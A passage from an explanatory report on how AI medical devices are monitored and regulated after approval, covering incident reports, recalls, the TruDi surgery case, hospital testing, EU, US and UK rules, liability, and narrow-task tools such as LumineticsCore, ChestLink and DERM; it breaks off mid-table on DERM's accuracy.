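| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

An investigator needs to know when an incident happened to work out which version of the software was running, and where it happened to tell whether the fault affects one hospital or all of them.

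An incident report doesn't show that the device caused the harm. In both reports of a death, a relative had told the maker of the glucose meter that the user had died, and the reports describe the deaths as unrelated to the meter. In another case, a patient had a negative result from software that assesses blood flow to the heart, and later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. The maker reported an injury, then traced the error to an analyst's mistake, not the software.

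A low count doesn't show that a product is safe either. One system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the staff they were meant for. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each product. If one product has 20 reports from a million scans and another has two from a thousand, the second has a hundred times as many reports per scan but appears ten times safer in the database. Counts also make a maker that reports diligently look worse than one that doesn't.

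### Recalls

A recall is a maker's correction or removal of a faulty product, so it is firmer evidence of a fault than an incident report. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

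Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. The 43% is a share of recalls; about 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall within a year of clearance. The comparison may exaggerate the difference because many AI devices are new, and a device on sale for 18 months cannot yet have had a recall in its third year, whereas the earlier figure for all devices came from products that the FDA authorised between 2008 and 2017.

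*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices had been recalled and 5.2% had adverse event reports, and describes both rates as lower than those for other 510(k) devices. This could mean that AI devices are safer or that people notice fewer of their faults.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), but an update weakens this finding. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024. Of these, 43 were recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation.

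| Type of device | Devices | Share with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Recall rates differ widely between devices with and without a clinical study, but they also differ widely between hardware and software, because a scanner that contains AI can be recalled for a loose part or an overheating cable. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, but Ren and colleagues did. For a typical device with no earlier safety reports, Ren and colleagues estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the two estimates are too uncertain to tell apart. Their method deliberately shrinks weak associations, so the true difference may be somewhat larger.

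The 2.1% for software alone is hard to interpret because software faults are easier to overlook than broken hardware. Makers can also correct software with an ordinary update, and Lee and colleagues counted only corrections labelled as recalls.

Ren and colleagues also searched for warnings in MAUDE and in the safety notices that makers had published in 18 European countries. They found none in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though some warnings may have used a different product name. This suggests that incident reports often play little part in exposing faults, and that makers find many of them themselves.

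### A contested case in sinus surgery

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The new software recognises parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest safe path between two points the surgeon chooses.

TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments.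 In one case, the surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull.

Two patients who each had a stroke after an artery was damaged have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One lawsuit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the claims.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it only distributed the system. The lawsuits were still under way in February 2026.

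Reports about TruDi rose from about three a year to about 25 after 2021, but Reuters gives no figures for how often surgeons used it. If they used it nine times as often, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and publicity can prompt more of them. Some malfunctions happened before the system had any AI. The two lawsuits concern operations by the same surgeon, so they are not independent evidence about the product.

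Integra is therefore right that the reports don't prove its system caused the injuries, but they don't rule that out either, and the jump is large enough to justify an investigation. Investigators would need the number of operations before and after the change, and a record of whether the AI features were on in each case. They would also need to compare the instrument's position on the screen with its true position, which a scan after the operation may help to establish.

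Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. In 16 of them, AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had allegedly failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one such event. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed and said that no patient came to harm.

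The FDA also needs staff to interpret these reports. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its units left in 2025, through layoffs or by choice, and that a unit that wrote policy on AI devices lost about a third of its 30 staff. Two former employees said some reviewers' workload had nearly doubled. The health department responded that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

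### Which hospitals test their own AI

If regulators learn little from incident reports, hospitals' own checks matter more. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias. About a quarter of all US hospitals were therefore using such models without having checked their accuracy locally.

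Hospitals were more likely to test if they developed their own models, belonged to a larger health system or had high operating margins. The hospitals reported their own testing, and a single test before launch would count the same as monthly tests, so the share that keep monitoring after launch could be much lower.

Monitoring an AI product takes as much staff time at a small hospital as at a large one. If a hospital has 20 AI products and checking each one takes a day a month, the checks take 240 days a year, or roughly the work of one full-time analyst. Ten hospitals that use the same products in the same record system could share much of that work, but an independent rural hospital has to do all of it. It also has fewer patients, so it needs longer to collect enough cases to detect a decline in a product's performance.

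A more recent survey suggests that even the people responsible for safety often don't know how well their AI is working. ECRI asked 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. About 31% had, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and may not be typical, so these figures can't be used to estimate an error rate. But the share who were unsure matters, because people can't report errors they don't recognise. Respondents encountered AI scribes more often than any other AI tool, and most scribes fall outside the FDA's reporting system.

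Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, says health systems have ethical and legal duties to manage risks to their patients, and recommends that they decide who is accountable for each tool for as long as they use it. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA in December 2025 to concentrate monitoring on higher-risk devices, fit any new duties into existing rules, and address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. A hospital without the staff to monitor AI might choose not to buy it, and its patients would lose any benefit.

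### New ways to collect evidence

In August 2026 ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to AI, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). Hospitals and clinicians have used this free, confidential service since 1972 to report problems with medical devices. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and issues hazard warnings when it identifies a risk.

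The network avoids some of MAUDE's limits. It accepts reports about any AI tool used in care, including those that are not legally devices, and about errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. Confidentiality may reassure staff who fear blame. But reporting is voluntary and still depends on someone noticing the error and suspecting the software. By November, ECRI had begun to receive reports about AI.

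On 18 November 2026 ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. The aim is to measure how a device performs over time where clinicians use it, which could reveal unreported faults. Health Data Management reports that he was looking for US hospitals to take part but gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December.

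The most detailed description is in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), an article by a doctor who runs a health AI company. Yesil writes that a group of hospitals will advise ECRI, which will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use and publish the results in reports and on public dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. If the 12 months begin after that, the full results will not be ready before 2028.

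Yesil calls the project a nationwide surveillance system that will work in real time. Schabacker describes it more modestly, and so far it can only be judged as a plan. Hospitals with their own data scientists will find it easiest to volunteer, but their results may be a poor guide to how the same software performs at a small hospital with older scanners and nobody checking it. ECRI could reduce this problem by recruiting some small hospitals and paying for their analysis.

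Registries could pool results from many hospitals. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, plans to let health systems share how AI models perform locally, using agreed measures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. The American College of Radiology, a professional society, has a registry for imaging AI called Assess-AI. A registry can provide the number of patients on whom a product was used, which MAUDE lacks, and can help a hospital check whether its software performs worse there than elsewhere.

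The pooled figures are only as reliable as the answers that hospitals compare the software with. If a registry scores imaging AI against radiologists' reports, the man's March scan would count as a success, because the software and the radiologist both called it clear. To count it as a miss, the registry would have to link the scan to his November cancer diagnosis, even if another hospital made that diagnosis.

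## What regulators require after approval

Registries and ECRI's project rely on volunteers. Once a device is on sale, most of the duties now in force fall on its maker, which must collect complaints, report serious harm and get permission for large changes. The European Union has passed a law that adds logging and human oversight, but it has postponed those duties for medical devices until 2028. The newest ideas in the United States and Britain are still proposals.

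### The EU's device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires makers to gather and analyse data on each device's performance and safety for as long as it is in use. Makers of Class IIa devices must update a safety report at least every two years, and makers of higher-class devices must do so every year. A maker normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if a patient has died and two if there is a serious threat to public health.

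The Regulation also requires makers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This comes close to a duty to detect drift, but it depends on somebody noticing the incidents. The law does not require makers to measure sensitivity once a product is on sale.

Under the Regulation, the unique device identifier for software has a product code and a version code. A bug fix or security patch changes only the version code. A change that affects performance, safety or the interpretation of data requires a new product code, and the Regulation gives a new or modified algorithm as an example. If version 4.2 of the lung software contained a retrained model, its product code should therefore differ from that of version 4.1.

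But the Regulation requires hospitals to store these codes only for the highest-risk implants, though individual countries can go further. A hospital can therefore comply with EU device law without recording which software version analysed which scan.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, passed in 2024, covers AI in every industry. It classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. This includes most software that reads scans or predicts sepsis but excludes Class I products. Both manufacturers and hospitals have duties under the Act.

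| | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build software that records events automatically, and keep any logs it holds for at least six months | Keep any logs it holds for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the product so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Give the job to people with the training and authority to do it |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's life | Watch how it works, tell the maker about risks and suspend use if necessary |

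These duties do not yet bind makers or users of medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. A device already on sale by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. That gives a maker a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when retraining would help patients.

These duties could also change before they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these requirements would apply to them only through later rules made under device law. Makers had complained that they had to satisfy two overlapping laws.

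Even once fully in force, the Act would not guarantee the records needed to investigate a past case. In the example of the man whose missed cancer was found eight months after his scan, a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have met the Act's minimum but lost the evidence. The Act also says the period should suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could reasonably expect years for cancer software. It doesn't list what a medical device's log must contain, so a log could satisfy the general wording without showing what the radiologist saw before signing the report.

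The Act's rules on human oversight require makers to help users stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is weak protection, since even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when given flawed advice. The requirement that overseers have authority may matter more, for example when a nurse wants an alarm's threshold changed.

### American law as it stands

American law requires makers and hospitals to report certain harms, and the FDA can order makers of some devices to run a surveillance study. But no general rule requires makers of cleared AI devices to keep measuring the devices' accuracy. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules tie new testing after release to design changes. A sepsis alarm can get worse without a design change, for example because the laboratory renames a test.

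The law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then carry out the changes listed in the plan without a new application. The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it and what could go wrong.

For example, the maker of the lung software might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the retrained version to find at least 90% of nodules on a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. The maker could release the new version directly to hospitals only if it passed. The maker could not use the plan to add rib fracture detection, which would be a new intended use.

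The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They suit a maker that controls its own model and knows what it wants to change, but are much less suitable for a product built on another company's language model, because that company decides when to replace the model and the device maker can't describe one that doesn't exist yet.

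### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. The web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, so nobody has to follow what it describes.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices suggests judging risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, in four steps: it gives information, directs the user towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The second is how badly somebody could be hurt by relying on a wrong output. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such software cleared, describes some of the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

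| | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Software advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs the emergency department |
| Software acts alone | Prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Advice about chest pain ranks high on this scheme, even though the software only produces text, because a patient who follows bad advice may die at home.

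A product's position on the grid can change with context. According to the law firm WSGR, the same answer may carry more risk when it goes to a patient, or to a generalist instead of a specialist, since they are less able to check it. The FDA also considers both kinds of triage error. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that sending too few people to hospital delays care, while sending too many leads to unnecessary treatment, anxiety and, over time, less trust in the tool.

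Covington finds the grid a useful start but notes that it doesn't settle whether a given function is a device, how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to use them only for managing risk and setting evidence requirements. It fears that the grid will become a new classification system in practice. It also warns that sharp lines between categories would tempt makers to design around them instead of reducing risk. That worry is fair, since a maker's wording already has a large effect on how Britain regulates AI scribes.

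### Testing software as a trainee

The second idea is competency-based testing, modeled on how doctors qualify. A maker cannot test every question a patient might ask a chatbot, so the FDA would test a sample of its abilities. The test would cover the finished product, including its instructions, reference sources and safety filters, and a good score for the language model alone would not be enough.

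The first stage is benchmarking, on sets of test cases that makers can reuse. The FDA lists ten elements, nine of which cover safety, clinical proficiency and how well performance holds up across different patients and wordings. The tenth applies to agents and includes whether the software stops for human approval before it does something irreversible. Several elements match failures that researchers have found in language models: not asking follow-up questions, changing an answer when the question is reworded, and not admitting uncertainty. Refusing too often would also count against a product.

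The next stage, clinical confirmation, tests the product in something closer to care. In rising order of rigour, the options are:

1. running it on past patients' data;
2. shadow mode;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
4. clinicians' judgements of its answers in real cases;
5. a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

Not every product would need a prospective study. The FDA also asks what the software's results should be compared with. Options include the consensus of a panel of clinicians, a typical clinician's performance and the care a patient would get without the device, which might be a long wait for a specialist. The choice could decide whether a product passes, because a triage chatbot that does worse than an emergency doctor may still do better than a parent using a search engine.

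Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, thinks the new terms may mostly rename the verification and validation that makers already do. She argues that the FDA should first have explained how to write a specification for software whose outputs vary, because the pass mark has to come from that specification. The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it implies general ability. It would prefer that makers test particular tasks and state where the system is unreliable.

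### More uncertainty now, more monitoring later

In its most consequential proposal, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks when authorising a generative AI device, in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. It describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmark tests on a schedule and after changes to the model, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift. It also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work and who would check them.

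Innolitics, a consultancy, argues strongly for trading studies before release for monitoring afterwards. It says a study before release measures one version on one set of patients, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues as the product and its patients change, and finds failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells its services to makers of such devices and has lobbied for this change since 2024, but its argument is strong for rare errors. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, clinicians would have to read about 3,000 answers. Few companies could pay for that before they had any customers.

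When regulators rely on monitoring after release, patients receive a tool's errors until the monitoring finds them. Suppose 1,000 people a week use a triage chatbot and clinicians review 50 of its conversations, or 5%. On average, reviewers will see one in every 20 dangerous answers, however common such answers are. If 3% of answers are dangerous, reviewers will probably notice within a week, after about 20 people have had bad advice. If 0.3% are dangerous, it will take about seven weeks, and about 20 people will still have had bad advice by then.

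The only way to lower that number is to review a larger share. A maker could start with 50 users a week and have clinicians read every conversation before the advice reaches the patient, then widen access as evidence builds. Without such limits, lighter testing before release shifts risk from the company's investors to its first patients.

The FDA's guidance on weighing benefit and risk already lets manufacturers settle some questions about a device's effectiveness with data collected after release, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. It is now trying a version of the idea in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

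### Responses to the paper

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time of *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. According to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), they came from patients, providers and device companies. The commenters disagree as much about who should do the monitoring as about whether it is needed.

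Vaidya reports that provider groups want the makers to be responsible. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomes the attention to monitoring because she considers current standards too loose. She thinks vendors should supply products that keep working well, which in her experience they don't always do, and hospitals should vet the products and use them responsibly.

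Device companies have been less keen on new duties. An earlier FDA request for comment, in 2025, drew more than 100 responses on monitoring AI devices in real use. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while companies asked the FDA to rely on its existing rules, according to Healthcare Dive. It is inconsistent for companies to want the lighter premarket test but oppose the monitoring meant to make up for it. However, the firms that responded in 2025 may not be the ones now building chatbots, and they were offered nothing in return for more monitoring.

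The FDA may also lack the legal power to enforce monitoring after approval. The agency says on its web page that the paper does not address whether the ideas fit within its existing authority. Lenz thinks the premarket ideas do, but that the monitoring ideas may require new powers. If so, and the FDA eased its premarket demands before Congress authorised the monitoring, it would give up its main control over these products in exchange for only a promise of monitoring.

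Formal policy could be slow. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency can set policy one product at a time. The agency told MedTech Dive that it had not yet authorised any device using generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, citing an UpDoc product the FDA cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model for the conversation and fixed rules for the medicine.

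### Britain's staged plan

Britain's binding rules resemble the EU's device law. Since June 2025, device makers selling in Great Britain have had to follow a written surveillance plan and report serious incidents by set deadlines.

The proposals come from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which can only advise. It published 44 recommendations on 10 September. On 6 October the government accepted all 44 and set out its first priorities and next steps, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance does not change the law, so makers will have new duties only when ministers or Parliament pass new rules, or when the MHRA changes how it applies existing ones.

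The central recommendation is staged authorisation, the L-plates scheme. A new model would first be used under close supervision and strict limits, and would get fuller authorisation after it had proved safe and effective in real care. HTN reports that the first stage could involve partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls and evidence-gathering.

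This is the American trade-off with a limit on the number of patients exposed. Its weakness is that the first hospitals will tend to be those ready for AI, with modern scanners, good data and staff who can investigate a fault. The London mammography team found that its software needed a new threshold for recent machines, and a small hospital without such a team might never discover this. The MHRA could address this weakness by requiring a product to perform well in at least one ordinary hospital before it moves up a stage. It would also have to decide in advance which results would return a product to an earlier stage.

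The Royal College of Radiologists reports that the Commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's life and public access to safety information. If the lung software began to miss nodules on images from one type of scanner, a hospital that published its monitoring results could warn every other owner of that scanner, including those too small to detect the decline themselves. The published results would need to include the number of scans, which the FDA's public database lacks.

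Stronger enforcement would give makers a reason to take part. MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) reports that the Commission suggests giving the MHRA more powers. These powers would matter most for products that makers have placed in Class I themselves.

The Commission drew partly on a public call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and received more than 700 responses, 68% from individuals and 32% from organisations. Respondents chose to take part, and a company that wants easier approval or a patient whom a chatbot has misled has more reason to write than someone who has never thought about the matter. The share of respondents who favoured a proposal is therefore a poor measure of national opinion. The responses are more useful as a list of problems, because it then doesn't matter much who sent them. The Commission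 also held public deliberation events and sought out groups that consultations seldom reach, which should have corrected some of the imbalance.

### When the model changes

All three jurisdictions began with rules for devices that stay the same, and all three are moving towards approving some changes in advance.

| | In force now | Proposed, or passed but not yet in force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A notified body generally has to approve a change that could affect safety or performance | Under the AI Act, a system that goes on learning needs no new assessment for changes that the first assessment covered (from August 2028) |
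| United States | The maker files again for a significant change unless an approved plan covers it | Repeating the benchmark tests after a change, and new ways to handle changes made by an outside model developer |
| Britain | The body that certified the device has to examine significant changes | A clear route for approving planned changes in advance, alongside staged authorisation |

When makers certify their own products, no outside body has to approve a change in any of these columns. The maker decides whether an update is significant.

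Unannounced changes by an outside developer, for example to the language model behind a triage chatbot, are harder to regulate. According to Covington, the FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could address them. The FDA also suggests that developers could voluntarily give it a confidential file describing a model's architecture, training data and known failures in healthcare, which device makers could then refer to in their applications. However, Innolitics reports that the FDA itself sees little incentive for developers to disclose this information.

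Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give up-to-date documentation to companies that build products on them. That would help the maker of a clinical chatbot understand a new model, but it does not clearly entitle the maker to a warning before the old one is withdrawn. A contract that fixes the model version would protect the maker better.

### Who answers for an error

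If version 4.2 of an AI tool misses a cancer, a radiologist signs the scan off as clear, and the delay harms the patient, device regulators can make the maker correct the software. They generally do not award compensation, which depends on liability law, and someone other than the maker is often liable.

In the EU, the maker of a defective product has to pay for the injury it causes even if nobody was careless. A new directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, confirms that software counts as a product and keeps the maker liable for defects introduced by its updates. A court can order the maker to hand over evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the maker refuses. Patients still have to show that the defect caused their injury, which is difficult if the hospital has no record of which version of the software analysed the scan.

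In the United States, whether an injured patient can sue a device's maker depends on state law and on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval protects makers of the highest-risk devices from many lawsuits under state law. Devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway, as nearly all AI devices are, mostly lack that protection. But courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and because a radiologist signs the report, a malpractice claim is the obvious first step.

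If regulators approved chatbots that performed as well as a typical clinician overall, an approved chatbot could still make some errors that no careful doctor would make. A patient affected by one of those errors would have a good reason to sue, even though the chatbot had met the regulator's standard.

In Britain, NHS hospitals pay for the negligence of their staff, so a claim over a missed cancer would usually go to the hospital. The strict liability law for products dates from 1987 and does not clearly cover software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, began reviewing that law in 2025.

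Patients want clear accountability, and the AI Commission's answer is that makers, healthcare organisations and professionals share the responsibility. That is accurate, but it could leave each of them assuming that another is checking. A workable division would hold each responsible for what it can control. The maker controls what goes into version 4.2, so it should answer for a model that misses nodules. The hospital chooses the settings and installs the updates, so it should answer for the server that was still running version 4.1 without anybody knowing. The radiologist should answer for ignoring a correct warning, and perhaps for missing an obvious nodule, but hardly for failing to detect a fault that shows only across hundreds of scans.

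## Tools limited to one narrow task or covered by a disclaimer

Makers and regulators can also prevent errors by restricting what a product does, for whom and with what equipment. Three products now make some decisions without a specialist because they work within such limits. LumineticsCore screens people with diabetes for eye disease, ChestLink reports normal chest X-rays, and DERM assesses skin lesions that might be cancer. Other products are limited only by a disclaimer, such as a chatbot's statement that it doesn't diagnose illness.

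### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | Failure it guards against | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disease | Only diabetic eye disease | Errors on illnesses nobody tested it on | The regulator polices the maker's claims |
| Excluded patients | No pregnant women | Errors on patients unlike those in the trial | Staff who ask the right questions |
| Required equipment | One model of camera | Wrong scores on unfamiliar machines | The maker's instructions, then the clinic |
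| Refusal on poor input | No result from a blurred photograph | A confident answer from a useless image | The software |
| Second reader only | A dermatologist checks every lesion the software clears | Missed disease | The hospital |
| Use only while evidence is collected | Three years of use, then a review | Permanent adoption on thin evidence | The body that set the condition |

Only the refusal works without anyone's cooperation. Software can't tell from a photograph of an eye whether the patient is pregnant, so staff have to ask. A regulator can stop the maker from advertising the product for pregnant women, but it won't know when a clinic forgets to ask.

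### Diabetic eye screening: LumineticsCore

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness. About half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, according to the FDA (2018). In April 2018, the agency allowed IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, on the market. It was the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. An assistant in a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye, and the software advises either a visit to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months.

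The approved use covers adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only images from the Topcon NW400 camera. People with blurred vision, floaters or lasting loss of vision should not have the test, nor should anyone who has had laser treatment, injections or surgery in the eye. Pregnant women are excluded because retinopathy can advance very quickly in pregnancy, so a repeat test in a year could come too late.

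The FDA's review summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes a trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never done so before and had four hours of training. Specialist readers graded separate, more detailed images without knowing the software's result. Among the 819 people with usable results from both the software and the readers, the software found 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4% (95% confidence interval 81.9% to 92.9%) against a target of 85%. Its specificity was 89.5%, against a target of 82.5%.

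The software therefore missed 25 people who needed a specialist and referred about 65 who did not, so roughly 73% of its referrals were right. The researchers had deliberately recruited some people with poorly controlled diabetes, and nearly a quarter of the participants had the eye disease. In a clinic where 10% have it, only about half of the referrals would be right. Unnecessary referrals matter less here than false sepsis alarms do, since they give patients an eye examination that most guidelines recommend anyway.

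Another 33 people got no result, usually because the images were too poor. According to the label, clinics should retest such patients immediately or refer them, and a failure after drops have widened the pupils may itself indicate a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy. Withholding a result protects these patients only if someone arranges the retest or referral.

The FDA also accepted a protocol that defines how large a software change must be to require a new application. It cleared a later version in 2021 based on software and usability tests, without new clinical data, according to Innolitics' *K203629*. The current maker, Digital Diagnostics, still restricts the product to the same camera and to people aged 22 or over, according to its *LumineticsCore* page. A rival, AEYE Health, ran two prospective studies to get its software cleared for a handheld camera. The software's sensitivity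 was 92% to 93%, and more than 99% of patients got a result, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*. In that case the equipment limit worked, because the company had to produce new evidence for a new camera.

There is also evidence that AI screening gets people to specialists. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports a study in which people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as the comparison group to attend a follow-up appointment. Higher attendance does not show that sight was saved, but patients with retinopathy must attend to be treated.

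### Normal chest X-rays: ChestLink

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on a chest X-ray if it is confident that the image shows nothing that needs action. It sends every other image to a radiologist. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives two reasons for stopping at normal images: radiologists often disagree about abnormal ones, and they know the patient's history, which the software does not have.

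In 2022 Oxipit's product received a CE mark in Class IIb, the EU class for software whose errors could cause a serious deterioration in health. Software whose errors could cause death belongs in Class III. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, an analysis by the British consultancy Hardian Health, finds the lower class reasonable for X-rays that would otherwise wait months in a backlog, but criticizes Oxipit for not saying publicly whether the product was also meant for emergency departments.

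In a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays from primary care, ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, according to Oxipit (2022). The low specificity means only that radiologists still read nearly two-thirds of the normal images, whereas in a sepsis alarm it would cause far too many false alerts. If 800 of 1,000 patients had normal X-rays, ChestLink would report about 291 of them by itself and wrongly clear about 0.4 of the 200 abnormal ones, so roughly one in 700 of its reports would be wrong. The true figure could be higher, because the study can count an abnormality as missed only if a human reader saw it. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* reports that in a Danish study of 1,529 patients, the software could have taken over up to 28% of normal X-rays, and the researchers found no major mistake.

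Oxipit recommends that a hospital adopt ChestLink in three stages. The software first analyses the hospital's old images, then drafts reports that staff check, and only then reports on its own. These stages would reveal whether the software misreads images from a particular scanner, provided that the hospital doesn't rush the second stage.

A CE mark does not make every use lawful. Hardian Health reads British and EU radiation law as requiring a trained human to evaluate each X-ray, so a hospital could own a certified product and still be unable to use it without human review. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. It now sells Oxipit's software for adult X-rays, and Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends it to hospitals that already use a semi-autonomous version.

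### Skin lesions: DERM

DERM, from Skin Analytics, has a Class III CE mark. In the NHS it mainly assesses adults whom a GP has referred urgently for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and the software sorts it into one of several types. If the lesion shows features of two types, the software chooses the more serious one. Patients whose lesions look benign leave the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for, and a dermatologist reviews everyone else.

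The main argument for using DERM is that there are too few dermatologists. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, and in 2023/24 about 120,000 people waited longer than the 28-day standard for an answer, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, at first proposed only further research. Its final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company collects evidence. The committee had two main comparisons.

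| | DERM alone | Dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with remote review of images: sensitivity | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Compared with remote review of images: specificity | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Compared with a face-to-face examination: sensitivity | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| Compared with a face-to-face examination: specificity | 45.0% | 77.4% |

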